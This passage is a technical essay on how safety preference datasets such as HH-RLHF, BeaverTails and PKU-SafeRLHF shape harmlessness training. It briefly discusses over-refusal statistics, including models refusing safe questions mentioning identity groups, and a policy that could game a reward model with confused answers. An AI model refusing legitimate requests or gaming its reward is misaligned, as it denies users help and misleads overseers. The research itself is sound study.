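$$I(w) = (h_A - h_B)^2\,P(1-P)$$

The first factor is 1 for a mixed pair and 0 for any other. The second factor is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives each response a 50% chance. For the wifi refusal and the app recommendation, where $P$ was 88%, it is about 0.105. At 99% it is 0.0099, so about 25 such pairs provide as much information as one even pair. Shen, Sun and Ton compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is.

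A reward model can therefore learn more from borderline pairs than from blatant ones. If one response is a courteous refusal and the other is a crude insult followed by instructions for a crime, a reward model can rank them correctly from tone alone. In a borderline pair, the harmful response might be polite, warn that the plan may be illegal and then explain how to do it, as Guanaco often did, while the harmless response is a curt refusal. Politeness and thoroughness favour the harmful response, so only the harm can explain the label. A reward model that had learned to reward warnings would probably give these two responses similar scores, so it would learn more from this pair than from the first.

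However, people are also more likely to disagree about borderline pairs, and careless labels on them can teach a model the wrong preference. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection methods on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, using an existing reward model in place of human labellers. The best and most stable methods chose sets of pairs that were uncertain and also differed from each other in many ways. These methods did better than picking only the most uncertain pairs, those closest to 50%, or the pairs with the largest predicted gap.

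The same researchers found that comparing responses to *different* prompts usually made labelling more efficient. For harm, if a developer draws each response from a randomly chosen prompt, variation between prompts no longer lowers the mixed-pair rate. The rate returns to $2m(1-m)$, which is again 50% for the model that always refuses half of the prompts. But all of that model's harmful responses would answer one set of prompts and all of its harmless responses another, so a reward model could learn to score the topic of the prompt.

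If harm were a single known feature, 198 mixed pairs would be plenty to estimate its weight. At $P = 88\%$ they provide about 20.8 units of information, which gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20.8}$, or 0.22, small enough to distinguish a weight of −2 from zero. But a reward model also has to learn to recognise harm in its many forms. If the 198 pairs were split evenly across the 14 categories that Dai and colleagues used, each category would have about 14.

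### Harm mixed up with other features

Mixed pairs can still mislead if the harmless response always differs in some other way too. Suppose it is always more polite, with a difference of 1 in $z$. The labels then depend only on the combined effect $v - w$. If that is 2, a model that penalises harm and ignores politeness ($w=-2$, $v=0$) fits the labels just as well as one that rewards politeness and ignores harm ($w=0$, $v=2$), however many pairs of this kind are added.

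Safe-safe pairs help here. A pair of refusals that differ only in politeness gives information about $v$, and once $v$ is known, the mixed pairs reveal $w$. If the mixed pairs provide $A$ units of information about the combined effect and the safe-safe pairs provide $C$ units about $v$, the information available about $w$ is:

$$I_{\text{available}}(w) = \frac{AC}{A+C}$$

The result is zero if there are no safe-safe pairs, because $C$ is then zero, or if there are no mixed pairs, because $A$ is then zero. Safe-safe pairs can therefore serve as controls, but only if labellers apply the same standard to both kinds of pair. Under the labelling rules that have labellers judge helpfulness when both responses are harmless, $v$ may differ between safe-safe and mixed pairs.

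Apologies are a likely misleading feature, because chatbots so often apologise when they refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how apologies affect AI judges. They paired responses on topics such as self-harm and misinformation with copies that opened with an apology for being unable to answer but were otherwise identical. The two versions were equally safe, so a good judge should have called a tie. Most of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 67 with Claude 3 Haiku. Command R preferred the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

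Making a response longer without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect, and most judges that reacted to it preferred the shorter version. The apology also mattered less when the two responses came from different models, changing one model's win rate by at most 15 points. These judges are older, but the pattern fits the formula. Superficial features influence a label most when the responses otherwise differ little, and a model that almost never misbehaves produces mostly such pairs.

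### What people's preferences record

Human labels can reflect other qualities too. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), doctors and other clinicians compared chatbots' answers to medical questions, picking the better answer and scoring both on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46.0% of the 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness scores, though it was less safe in only 4.0%. The two answers therefore tied on harmlessness in about 42% of the comparisons, and the preference in those cases must have come from something else.

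The researchers then tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different sets of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model with no useful features and closer to 1 for better predictions. It was 0.551 using accuracy and harmlessness scores, and 0.588 using length, clarity and completeness. The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preferences than safety does.

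That difference is small, and the two groups of features overlap a lot. All the features together gave a fit of 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures. Adding everything else to the safety scores improved the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to everything else improved it by about 0.143. A safe medical answer also needs to be clear and complete. The clinicians chose the answer that was better overall, so labels based only on harm would presumably follow safety more closely. The study is good evidence that a general preference label mixes safety with other qualities, but it doesn't measure the error rate of harmlessness labels.

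Research on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, makes it hard to attribute the preferences to any single feature. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model with 50 features to the preferences. Educational content had the largest positive weight, followed by a structure with clear sections. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence, and that refusals didn't strongly distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Averages over the whole collection may hide opposite effects, since labellers should favour refusals when requests are harmful and dislike them when requests are harmless.

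One remedy is to label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate labels were significantly safer than models trained on a single preference label. But the single-label models were trained with ordinary RLHF and the others with Safe RLHF, so the separate labels may not account for all of the improvement.

### Leaving out pairs that don't cross the line

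The most direct evidence on mixed pairs comes from *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes a reward model that scores the safety of chatbots' replies over several turns of conversation. The researchers trained it from Llama-2-7B, partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of more than 300,000 pairs that records whether each response is safe. In preliminary tests, including pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe made the reward model worse on the researchers' own test set. When they read these pairs, they found it hard to tell which response was safer, and they suspected that the labels added noise.

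They therefore kept only the 51,166 mixed pairs, about a sixth of the dataset. They added 42,393 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 20,034 new pairs in which GPT-3.5 rated one response at least three points safer than the other on a five-point scale. The finished model picked the preferred response in 72.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness test pairs. Meta's safety reward model, trained on about a million private comparisons, did so in 74.7%.

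This result supports the derivation, but not very strongly. The researchers don't say how much worse the reward model became, and they left out both kinds of same-category pair together, so it isn't clear which omission made it worse. They also didn't filter Anthropic's comparisons in the same way. Their test set may have favoured a model good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, which is what they needed it to do. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 71.0% on the Anthropic test, so accuracy on that test may be a poor measure of knowledge of harm in particular.

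*Safer-Instruct* (2023) reports a similarly disappointing result with DPO. Supervised training on HH-RLHF made a model more harmless, but DPO on the same dataset brought no further improvement. DPO did help on the researchers' own dataset, where the preferred and rejected responses came from different sources. They suspected that the HH-RLHF responses were too alike because one model had probably written both. Using different sources can strengthen the contrast, but a model may then learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of whether it is harmful.

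Some training methods treat mixed pairs separately. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO makes the safe response the preferred one in every mixed pair, even if the original label favoured the harmful response. Its loss then requires an extra margin between the two responses, but only in mixed pairs.

Some mixed pairs are easier to learn from than others. Kumar and colleagues trained only on mixed pairs and ranked them by whether the untrained model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe response or the unsafe one. They started with pairs where the model's answer was closer to the safe response, then updated the reference model as they moved to harder pairs. On unfamiliar test prompts, the harmful rate was on average 13.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary DPO. Hard pairs may therefore be more useful after a model has learned from easier ones, though updating the reference model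 could explain part of the gain.

### Measuring a whole dataset

Developers can also compare datasets without sorting every pair by hand. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed three measures: how much a reward model improves with more data, how well it tolerates wrong labels, and how similar the two responses in each pair are. They applied these measures to four public datasets, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

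A dataset's content mattered more than its size. SafeRLHF gave the best results in the safety category of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. With 30% of the labels flipped, most reward models kept around 90% of their best accuracy, but Llama2-7B trained on HH-RLHF kept only 78.9%. That is worse than it sounds, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy were 65%, guessing would keep 77% of it.

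HH-RLHF had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chatbot answers. But training on the less similar pairs clearly helped only the smallest reward model. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two responses differ in harm. Two harmless refusals can share few words, while safe and dangerous medical instructions may differ only in the dose.

A more specific measure is *preference variance*. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the preference in every pair, and calculate how much these probabilities vary. They prove that prompts with a low variance can produce only small DPO updates. If the score depends only on harm, with a gap of $g$ between harmless and harmful responses, the variance for a prompt is:

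$$\text{PVar} = 2p(1-p)\left(\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

This variance is the mixed-pair rate multiplied by a term for the strength of the preference. Guo and colleagues give a question about how to hack a computer as an example of high variance, because answers can range from compliance to refusal. For a model that always refuses, the variance on that question would be low. Real scores depend on more than harm, so a prompt can also have high variance because some answers are much better written. On UltraFeedback, the 10% of prompts with the highest variance trained a better model than the full dataset did, but the tests measured general answer quality, not safety.

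*SAFER* (2025) measures the safety content of each pair more directly. It finds features inside a reward model that respond to safe or unsafe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and scores a pair by how much the two responses differ on those features. Two equally safe refusals should score near zero, however different their wording. The method depends on the reward model having already learned useful safety features, which it may not have done if its training data contained few mixed pairs.

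### Degrees of harm

Treating harm as yes-or-no leaves out severity. One answer to the wifi question might name an app, and another might give complete instructions for breaking in. Both are harmful, but the second is worse, and a preference label can record that. If $h$ measures severity on a scale, an unsafe-unsafe pair carries information about harm whenever its responses differ in severity.

Because harmful responses differ in severity, preference data from a model that almost always misbehaves can teach more than data from one that almost never does. At a harmful rate of 99%, 9,801 of every 10,000 pairs contain two harmful responses, and a reward model can learn from them which harms are worse. At 1%, only one pair in 10,000 does, so differences in severity add almost nothing to what the dataset can teach. Even at 99%, the reward model might learn the wrong rule. If it learns to prefer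 less detail, it will probably favour refusals too, but if it learns to prefer more warnings, it may favour a harmful answer with a disclaimer over a refusal.

Severity also changes which pairs are most useful. The information in a pair now depends on the squared difference in severity as well as on $P(1-P)$, so two responses that are almost equally harmful provide little information, even if the model gives each a 50% chance of being worse. If the responses differ only in severity, information is highest at a score gap of about 2.4, where labellers would choose the expected label about 92% of the time. It falls to about 13% of the maximum at a gap of 0.5 and about 5% at a gap of 8. Blatant pairs still provide little information, and the best replacement is a pair with a clear but moderate difference in harm.

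Safe-safe pairs can still teach a model how to refuse well, if labellers know they are judging the quality of the refusal. But some pairs count as safe-safe only because of the judge's cutoff for harm. Raising the cutoff for one of Wan and colleagues' judges lowered its harmful rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. If every prompt had the same harmful rate, that change would lower the mixed-pair rate from 8.8% to 2.6% for the same responses. With the higher cutoff, where only a score of 5 is harmful, a pair with scores of 1 and 4 would count as safe-safe, although its label could still teach a reward model about harm.

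## What public harmlessness datasets contain

Much open research on harmlessness training relies on a few public datasets, so a low mixed-pair rate in any one of them affects many models. The best known is Anthropic's HH-RLHF. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that it had more than 1,000 citations and that developers had used it to train over 200 models. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two later datasets from a group at Peking University, label safety separately from helpfulness.

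### The model behind HH-RLHF

The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Bai and colleagues used three kinds of model during data collection, almost all with 52 billion parameters. An early context-distilled model wrote the responses for 42,000 of the red-teaming comparisons, and rejection sampling from the same model produced another 2,000. The later RLHF models wrote the responses for 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but for no red-teaming comparisons.

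Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had read a prompt that it no longer sees. Here the prompt was a set of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The original model reads the examples followed by some new text, and gives a probability to each possible continuation. A copy of the model reads the same text without the examples, and training adjusts the copy until its probabilities match. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

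$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y \mid C, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of examples, $x$ the new text, $y$ the continuation, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the copy. The finished copy behaves much like the original model does when the examples are in its prompt.

Nobody labels harmful responses during this process, so the copy should be about as safe as the prompted model. In Anthropic's red-teaming experiments, 14 such examples gave a model almost no protection. The model behind HH-RLHF therefore probably misbehaved fairly often under attack, which is useful in a model that generates responses for a harmlessness dataset.

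Better models would probably have produced pairs that were harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final preference model picked the preferred response in 74% of test pairs from the context-distilled model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the RLHF models.

### Labels that mark the worse response

Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from it. The other response became the preferred one in the training data. The dataset leaves out comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference, so it contains no ties.

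This procedure made conversations drift towards harm. Suppose a worker asks how to rob a bank, and one response refuses while the other suggests a quiet branch. The worker picks the suggestion and asks which day would be best. The next two responses then follow a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help. The dataset will contain few conversations in which an assistant keeps refusing under pressure, because the workers picked harmful responses over refusals. Bai and colleagues chose this design because they also wanted to find out how far people could push the models, but they came to think it had made training harder.

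During training, the policy's harmlessness scores climbed to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the preference model had seen few examples. Its helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they blamed this for the policies' exaggerated caution, such as the habit of recommending therapy.

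They advise collecting data in which people mostly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction. In early trials, though, workers who had to provoke harmful responses but pick the least harmful one sometimes got confused and labelled pairs wrongly.

Even with simpler instructions, the labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 test comparisons. If both groups made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would have picked the wrong response about a quarter of the time. The sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the 63% doesn't measure agreement about harm alone. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually poor, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

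The labels still carried information about harm. Bai and colleagues ran their preference model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside dataset of a few thousand conversations in which each chatbot reply is labeled harmful or harmless. The model gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores, even though other chatbots had written them.

### What the conversations contain

Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the red-teaming prompts by similarity and found ten main topics: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and an "irrelevant" group. Prompts in the last group, such as a question about what noises dinosaurs made, are very unlikely to get a harmful response from any model, so both responses in each pair will almost always be safe.

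The researchers then read about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of those that workers had marked as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups:

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. The researchers call these acceptable.
- In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless only because it failed. It wrote nonsense, misunderstood the question or repeated it.
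- In 43.7%, the conversation was harmful, and the worker had presumably preferred it because the alternative was worse.

In one of the harmful conversations, a user asks how to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant ends up recommending places to buy a slave.

These shares limit how many pairs can be mixed. If the labels are right, a pair with a harmful preferred response must also have a harmful rejected one. At least 43.7% of the pairs would then be unsafe-unsafe, and at most 56.3% could be mixed. The true share of mixed pairs could be much lower, since the researchers didn't classify the rejected responses.

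The quality of the harmless responses is a bigger problem. Among the conversations that weren't harmful, 79% were failures of ability. Pairing one of these failures with a harmful response can teach a reward model to prefer gibberish to a recipe for a bomb. That preference is correct, but it teaches little about how to refuse, and a policy could score well by giving confused responses.

The percentages are approximate. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the overall shares hardly changed. Workers steered the conversations towards harm, and the researchers judged each conversation as a whole, so some may have counted as harmful because of an earlier turn even if the last response was safe.

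### What models learn from HH-RLHF

To see what the data teach, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO. They picked older models so that any safe behaviour would come from the dataset. They trained each model on the helpfulness part alone, on all of HH-RLHF, or on a version without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound unsafe.

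After training on the helpfulness part alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe requests. The table shows the results for the other two versions.

| Starting model | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Unsafe requests refused, identity terms removed | Safe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 61.2% | 49.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
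| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 39.3% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 62.5% | 59.3% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

So training on the harmlessness comparisons does teach a model to refuse, but some of its refusals are confused, like those in the data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on only the helpfulness part. Many of these responses apologized for not understanding the question. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the refusals in the table may include some of these apologies.

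The models also learned to refuse more often when a prompt mentioned certain groups of people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe questions about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 20% of those about older people. This is another example of confounding. If a term appears mostly in conversations where the refusal is preferred, a model can learn to respond to the term instead of the request.

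Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe questions for almost all the groups tested, but all three models also refused unsafe requests less often. The filtered dataset was smaller and had fewer red-teaming examples about hate, so the models may have learned less about refusing. The researchers didn't intend the filtered dataset as an improvement on the original.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

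BeaverTails took many of its prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and its responses from Alpaca, the model that Dai and colleagues started from. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Developers can use the safety labels, which HH-RLHF lacks, to find pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

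Based on these labels, Chehbouni and colleagues report that 55% of responses were harmless and 45% of the preferred responses were harmful. It isn't clear whether the 55% covers all responses or only the preferred ones. They also ran a classifier on the harmless responses and estimated that 19% were unhelpful failures, well below the share they found in HH-RLHF.

PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails, has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled responses and 166,800 preference pairs. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. For each category of harm, *PKU-SafeRLHF* describes giving a model safety guidelines and 30 examples, then asking it for three questions that violated the guidelines, with violations ranging from minor to severe. A further step added a motive, for example by turning a bare question about dumping industrial wastewater into one from a factory owner who complains about treatment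 fees.

The responses come from three generations of Alpaca, built on LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3. None is a chat model with Meta's safety training. The researchers chose models of 7 or 8 billion parameters mainly because other academics could afford to train them, but the choice also made harmful responses more likely.

To make the two responses in a pair differ, the researchers generated one response and then ten more for the same prompt. They kept the three furthest in meaning from the first, as measured by a text-embedding model, removed garbled ones and selected from the rest. This probably raised the share of mixed pairs, because a refusal and a set of instructions should be far apart in meaning. But two harmful answers that suggest different methods can also be far apart.

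PKU-SafeRLHF extends the list of harms to 19 categories and adds three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Developers can use these labels to find pairs in which both responses are unsafe but differ in severity. However, the levels are hard to tell apart at the lower end. A classifier trained on them recognised only 47% of minor cases, compared with 85% of moderate ones.

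### Testing the 2026 audit

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF for mixed pairs. The model labeled 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Only 16.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

The published figures are enough to work out how common the other kinds of pair are. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, 17.8% of the preferred responses were safe, and 16.0% of pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, so both responses must have been safe in the remaining 1.8%. The table gives the full breakdown, which is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

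| Kind of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF, single-turn (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, safe response preferred | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Mixed, unsafe response preferred | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Safe-safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe-unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |

About 90% of the responses in the PKU-SafeRLHF sample were unsafe, compared with about 10% in the HH-RLHF sample. The formula $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the unsafe fraction, predicts that about 18% of pairs in each sample would be mixed, with one safe and one unsafe response. The observed rate was close to this in PKU-SafeRLHF, at 16.3%, but only 9.8% in HH-RLHF. Wide variation in harmful rates between prompts would produce a gap as large as HH-RLHF's.

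In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses were harmful and the label marked the less harmful one, as the annotators intended. DPO on such a pair still raises the probability of a harmful response, which is a good reason to remove the pair even though its label isn't wrong. Kumar and colleagues call the labels "effectively inverted", but an inverted label would favour an unsafe response over a safe one, and by their own figures only about 0.3% of pairs were like that.

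The audit almost certainly used PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness ranking. The dataset ranks each pair separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and Kumar and colleagues describe the preferred response only as the safer of the two. The helpfulness ranking would have favored the unsafe response in many of the mixed pairs, since full instructions for a crime are more helpful than a refusal, but the safe response was preferred in about 98% of them.

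The HH-RLHF figures are harder to interpret. The audit covered 49,388 single-turn pairs, more than all the red-teaming comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, so thousands of the pairs must come from the helpfulness part. The number is probably much higher, because a typical conversation has about four comparisons, and most of the red-teaming ones would come after the first turn and so not be single-turn pairs. Both responses to an ordinary helpfulness request, such as one for a recipe, will normally be safe. The 87.2% figure is therefore a good reason not to treat the whole dataset as safety data, but it doesn't measure how much a model can learn from the harmlessness part.

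In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means less helpful only in the helpfulness part of the dataset, but Kumar and colleagues use that meaning to explain why some rejected responses are safe. Their example is a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, where the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the red-teaming prompts, for which workers judged responses by harmfulness. Neither response gives an address, so this looks more like two safe responses with an arbitrary label than a preference for compliance.

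The mix of data also helps explain why the two audits of HH-RLHF differ so much. GPT-4o-mini labelled only 6.6% of preferred responses unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7% of preferred conversations harmful. Their audit covered only red-teaming conversations, many of which had several turns in which they could become harmful.

GPT-4o-mini may also have missed some harm. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 200 responses, 100 it had labelled safe and 100 it had labelled unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled them without seeing the model's labels. The model was wrong about 13 of the responses it had labelled safe and one it had labelled unsafe. If it made similar errors on the two datasets, both contain a larger share of unsafe responses than the audit reports. But the 200 responses were all to harmful requests from benchmarks, so the model's error rate on ordinary questions is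 probably lower.

By the dataset's own labels, about a sixth of the pairs in the version of PKU-SafeRLHF that Zhang and colleagues used were mixed, close to the audit's 16.3%. The overall share of unsafe responses doesn't seem to match the audit. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a classifier trained on the dataset caught 94% of unsafe responses in a test, wrongly flagged 7.65% of safe ones, and was right about 91% of the responses it flagged. These figures are consistent only if about 45% of the test responses were unsafe, half the share in the audit.

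If 45% of responses were unsafe and a sixth of pairs were mixed, nearly half of all pairs would be safe-safe, but the audit found hardly any. The judge's tendency to miss harm can't explain the discrepancy, because it would lower the audit's figure. Perhaps the test used a balanced set of responses, or the 43,452 audited pairs, about a quarter of the published total, came from a more harmful part of the dataset. Until someone compares the labels pair by pair, the 82.2% figure is best applied only to the audited sample.

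### Filtering for mixed pairs

Kumar and colleagues released PiKacHHU, a dataset of the 10,931 pairs that passed their filter. About 64% came from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged every pair to be mixed, but the filter tested only for safety, so the preferred response could still be confused or useless. GPT-4o-mini also classed 10.6% of the training prompts as not clearly harmful.

Some kinds of harm are rare in PiKacHHU. Hate, harassment and violence make up 27.4% of its prompts, while fraud makes up 2.5% and malware 2.1%. After ordinary DPO on this dataset, models still gave harmful responses to 36.2% of test requests about fraud, 24.2% of those about malware, and 7.1% of those about hate, harassment and violence. The harmful rate averaged 29.7% across categories with less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% across the rest. This pattern suggests that a high overall mixed-pair rate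 doesn't compensate for too few pairs about a particular harm, though fraud may simply be harder to recognise than hate speech.

Over-refusal was much rarer than in the experiments with HH-RLHF. Models trained on PiKacHHU with ordinary DPO refused between 0% and 1.6% of the safe XSTest requests. The filter can't be the only reason, because these models were also larger and much newer, and were probably better at understanding the questions.

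Mixed pairs can vary a lot in value. Kumar and colleagues built a second dataset of 45,175 mixed pairs, about four times as many as in PiKacHHU, by using BeaverTails annotators' labels to pair safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. They trained the same two models on each dataset with ordinary DPO and averaged the harmful rates over three sets of harmful requests. LLaMA-3-8B's rate fell from 92% to 22% with PiKacHHU, but only to 72% with BeaverTails. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 89% to 38% with PiKacHHU and to 58% with BeaverTails.

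The researchers suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier than PiKacHHU's. After training, the models gave the safe response a higher probability in only 61% to 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs, compared with 86% to 89% for PiKacHHU. BeaverTails also had less variety than its size suggests, since its 45,175 pairs came from only 4,617 prompts. PiKacHHU had an advantage in the test because GPT-4o-mini both selected its pairs and judged the final responses, so models trained on it had learned the judge's idea of harm rather than the BeaverTails annotators'.

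## How the same dataset acts on different starting models

Kumar and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train two versions of LLaMA-3-8B on their mixed pairs. One version had lost its safety guardrails, and its harmful rate on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 93.8% to 15.6%. The other was Meta's normal release, with its safety training intact. Its harmful rate was 0.0% after training on the pairs, but it had refused almost every request in the researchers' tests before that, so there was very little to improve.

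Those pairs could still teach a reward model to recognise harm, even if they barely change a policy that already refuses. After training, the LLaMA model without guardrails gave the safe response the higher probability in 88.9% of held-out pairs, and the normal release did so in 90.4%. The two models could tell safe from unsafe responses about equally well, although training had changed their behaviour by very different amounts.

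### How fast a policy learns when harm is rare

Take a policy that can do only two things in response to a prompt. It gives a harmful response with probability $p$ and a harmless one with probability $1-p$. The reward model scores the harmless response at $r_0$ and the harmful one $D$ points lower, so the expected reward is:

$$J = r_0 - pD$$

Training doesn't adjust $p$ directly. It adjusts the model's raw outputs, which in this case amount to the log-odds of harm, $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, the gradient of the expected reward is:

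$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = -D\,p(1-p)$$

The minus sign means that training lowers the odds of harm. The factor $p(1-p)$ is half the mixed-pair rate, because reinforcement learning also depends on contrast, here between the policy's own responses. The factor is 0.25 at a harmful rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, about 25 times smaller. If training followed this gradient exactly, with no KL penalty, cutting the harmful rate to a tenth of its starting value would take about 36 times as long from 1% as from 50%.

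In practice, developers estimate the gradient from samples. If a policy with a 1% harmful rate writes eight responses to a prompt, all eight will be harmless 92% of the time. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, score each response relative to the others for the same prompt. When all eight are harmless, the GRPO update can reflect only differences in tone, length or whatever else affects the reward.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result for policies with any number of possible responses:

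$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6L\gamma\,\operatorname{STD}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, and $\theta$ now stands for all the model's parameters. $L$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the model's outputs. STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses. If the responses score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, whether the scores are high or low. The result also covers PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm developers most often use for RLHF. Optimisers that rescale gradients don't solve the problem, because they rescale a whole batch at once, and prompts with little variation in reward still contribute little compared with the rest.

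In the two-outcome case, the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A tiny gradient doesn't matter much for a policy that always refuses harmful requests, but it's a serious problem for one that always complies.

### How far the KL penalty lets it go

The gradient determines how quickly a policy improves, and the KL penalty limits how far. The best policy re-weights the starting model's responses in proportion to $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so with two outcomes the best odds of harm are:

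$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-D/\beta}$$

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-D/\beta}$, whatever the starting rate. If $D/\beta$ is 3, the odds fall by a factor of about 20.

| Starting harmful rate | Gradient factor $p(1-p)$ | Best rate under the penalty | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | 83.1% | 15.9 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 30.9% | 59.1 |
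| 50% | 0.25 | 4.7% | 45.3 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.55% | 9.4 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.05% | 0.95 |

A policy that starts with a harmful rate of 1% can fall to 0.05%, which is a larger proportional improvement than from 50% to 4.7%. But the drop is less than one percentage point, and a test with 200 responses would probably miss it. Before training, such a test would contain about two harmful responses on average, and 13% of the time it would contain none. A low harmful rate therefore slows learning and makes improvement hard to detect, but doesn't rule it out.

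The result can be much worse than a model's average harmful rate suggests. Suppose a model has a harmful rate of 99% on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half. Its average is 50%, but the formula applies to each prompt separately, so the average falls only to 41.6%.

The size of the penalty matters too. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a score gap of 1 would make the optimal harmful rate practically zero from almost any starting point. Policies don't reach this optimum, because training stops early and reward models make mistakes. When the penalty is this weak, a policy's starting rate matters mainly because it affects how fast the policy learns.

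In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, ordinary DPO on the same dataset divided the average odds of harm across three sets of harmful requests by about 41 for LLaMA-3-8B without guardrails, 25 for Yi-1.5-9B and 13 for Qwen3-8B. If $D/\beta$ depended only on the dataset, training to the optimum would have divided the odds by the same number in every model. Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B started from similar harmful rates, so something besides the starting rate must explain why the data worked so much better on LLaMA.

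### When almost every response is harmful

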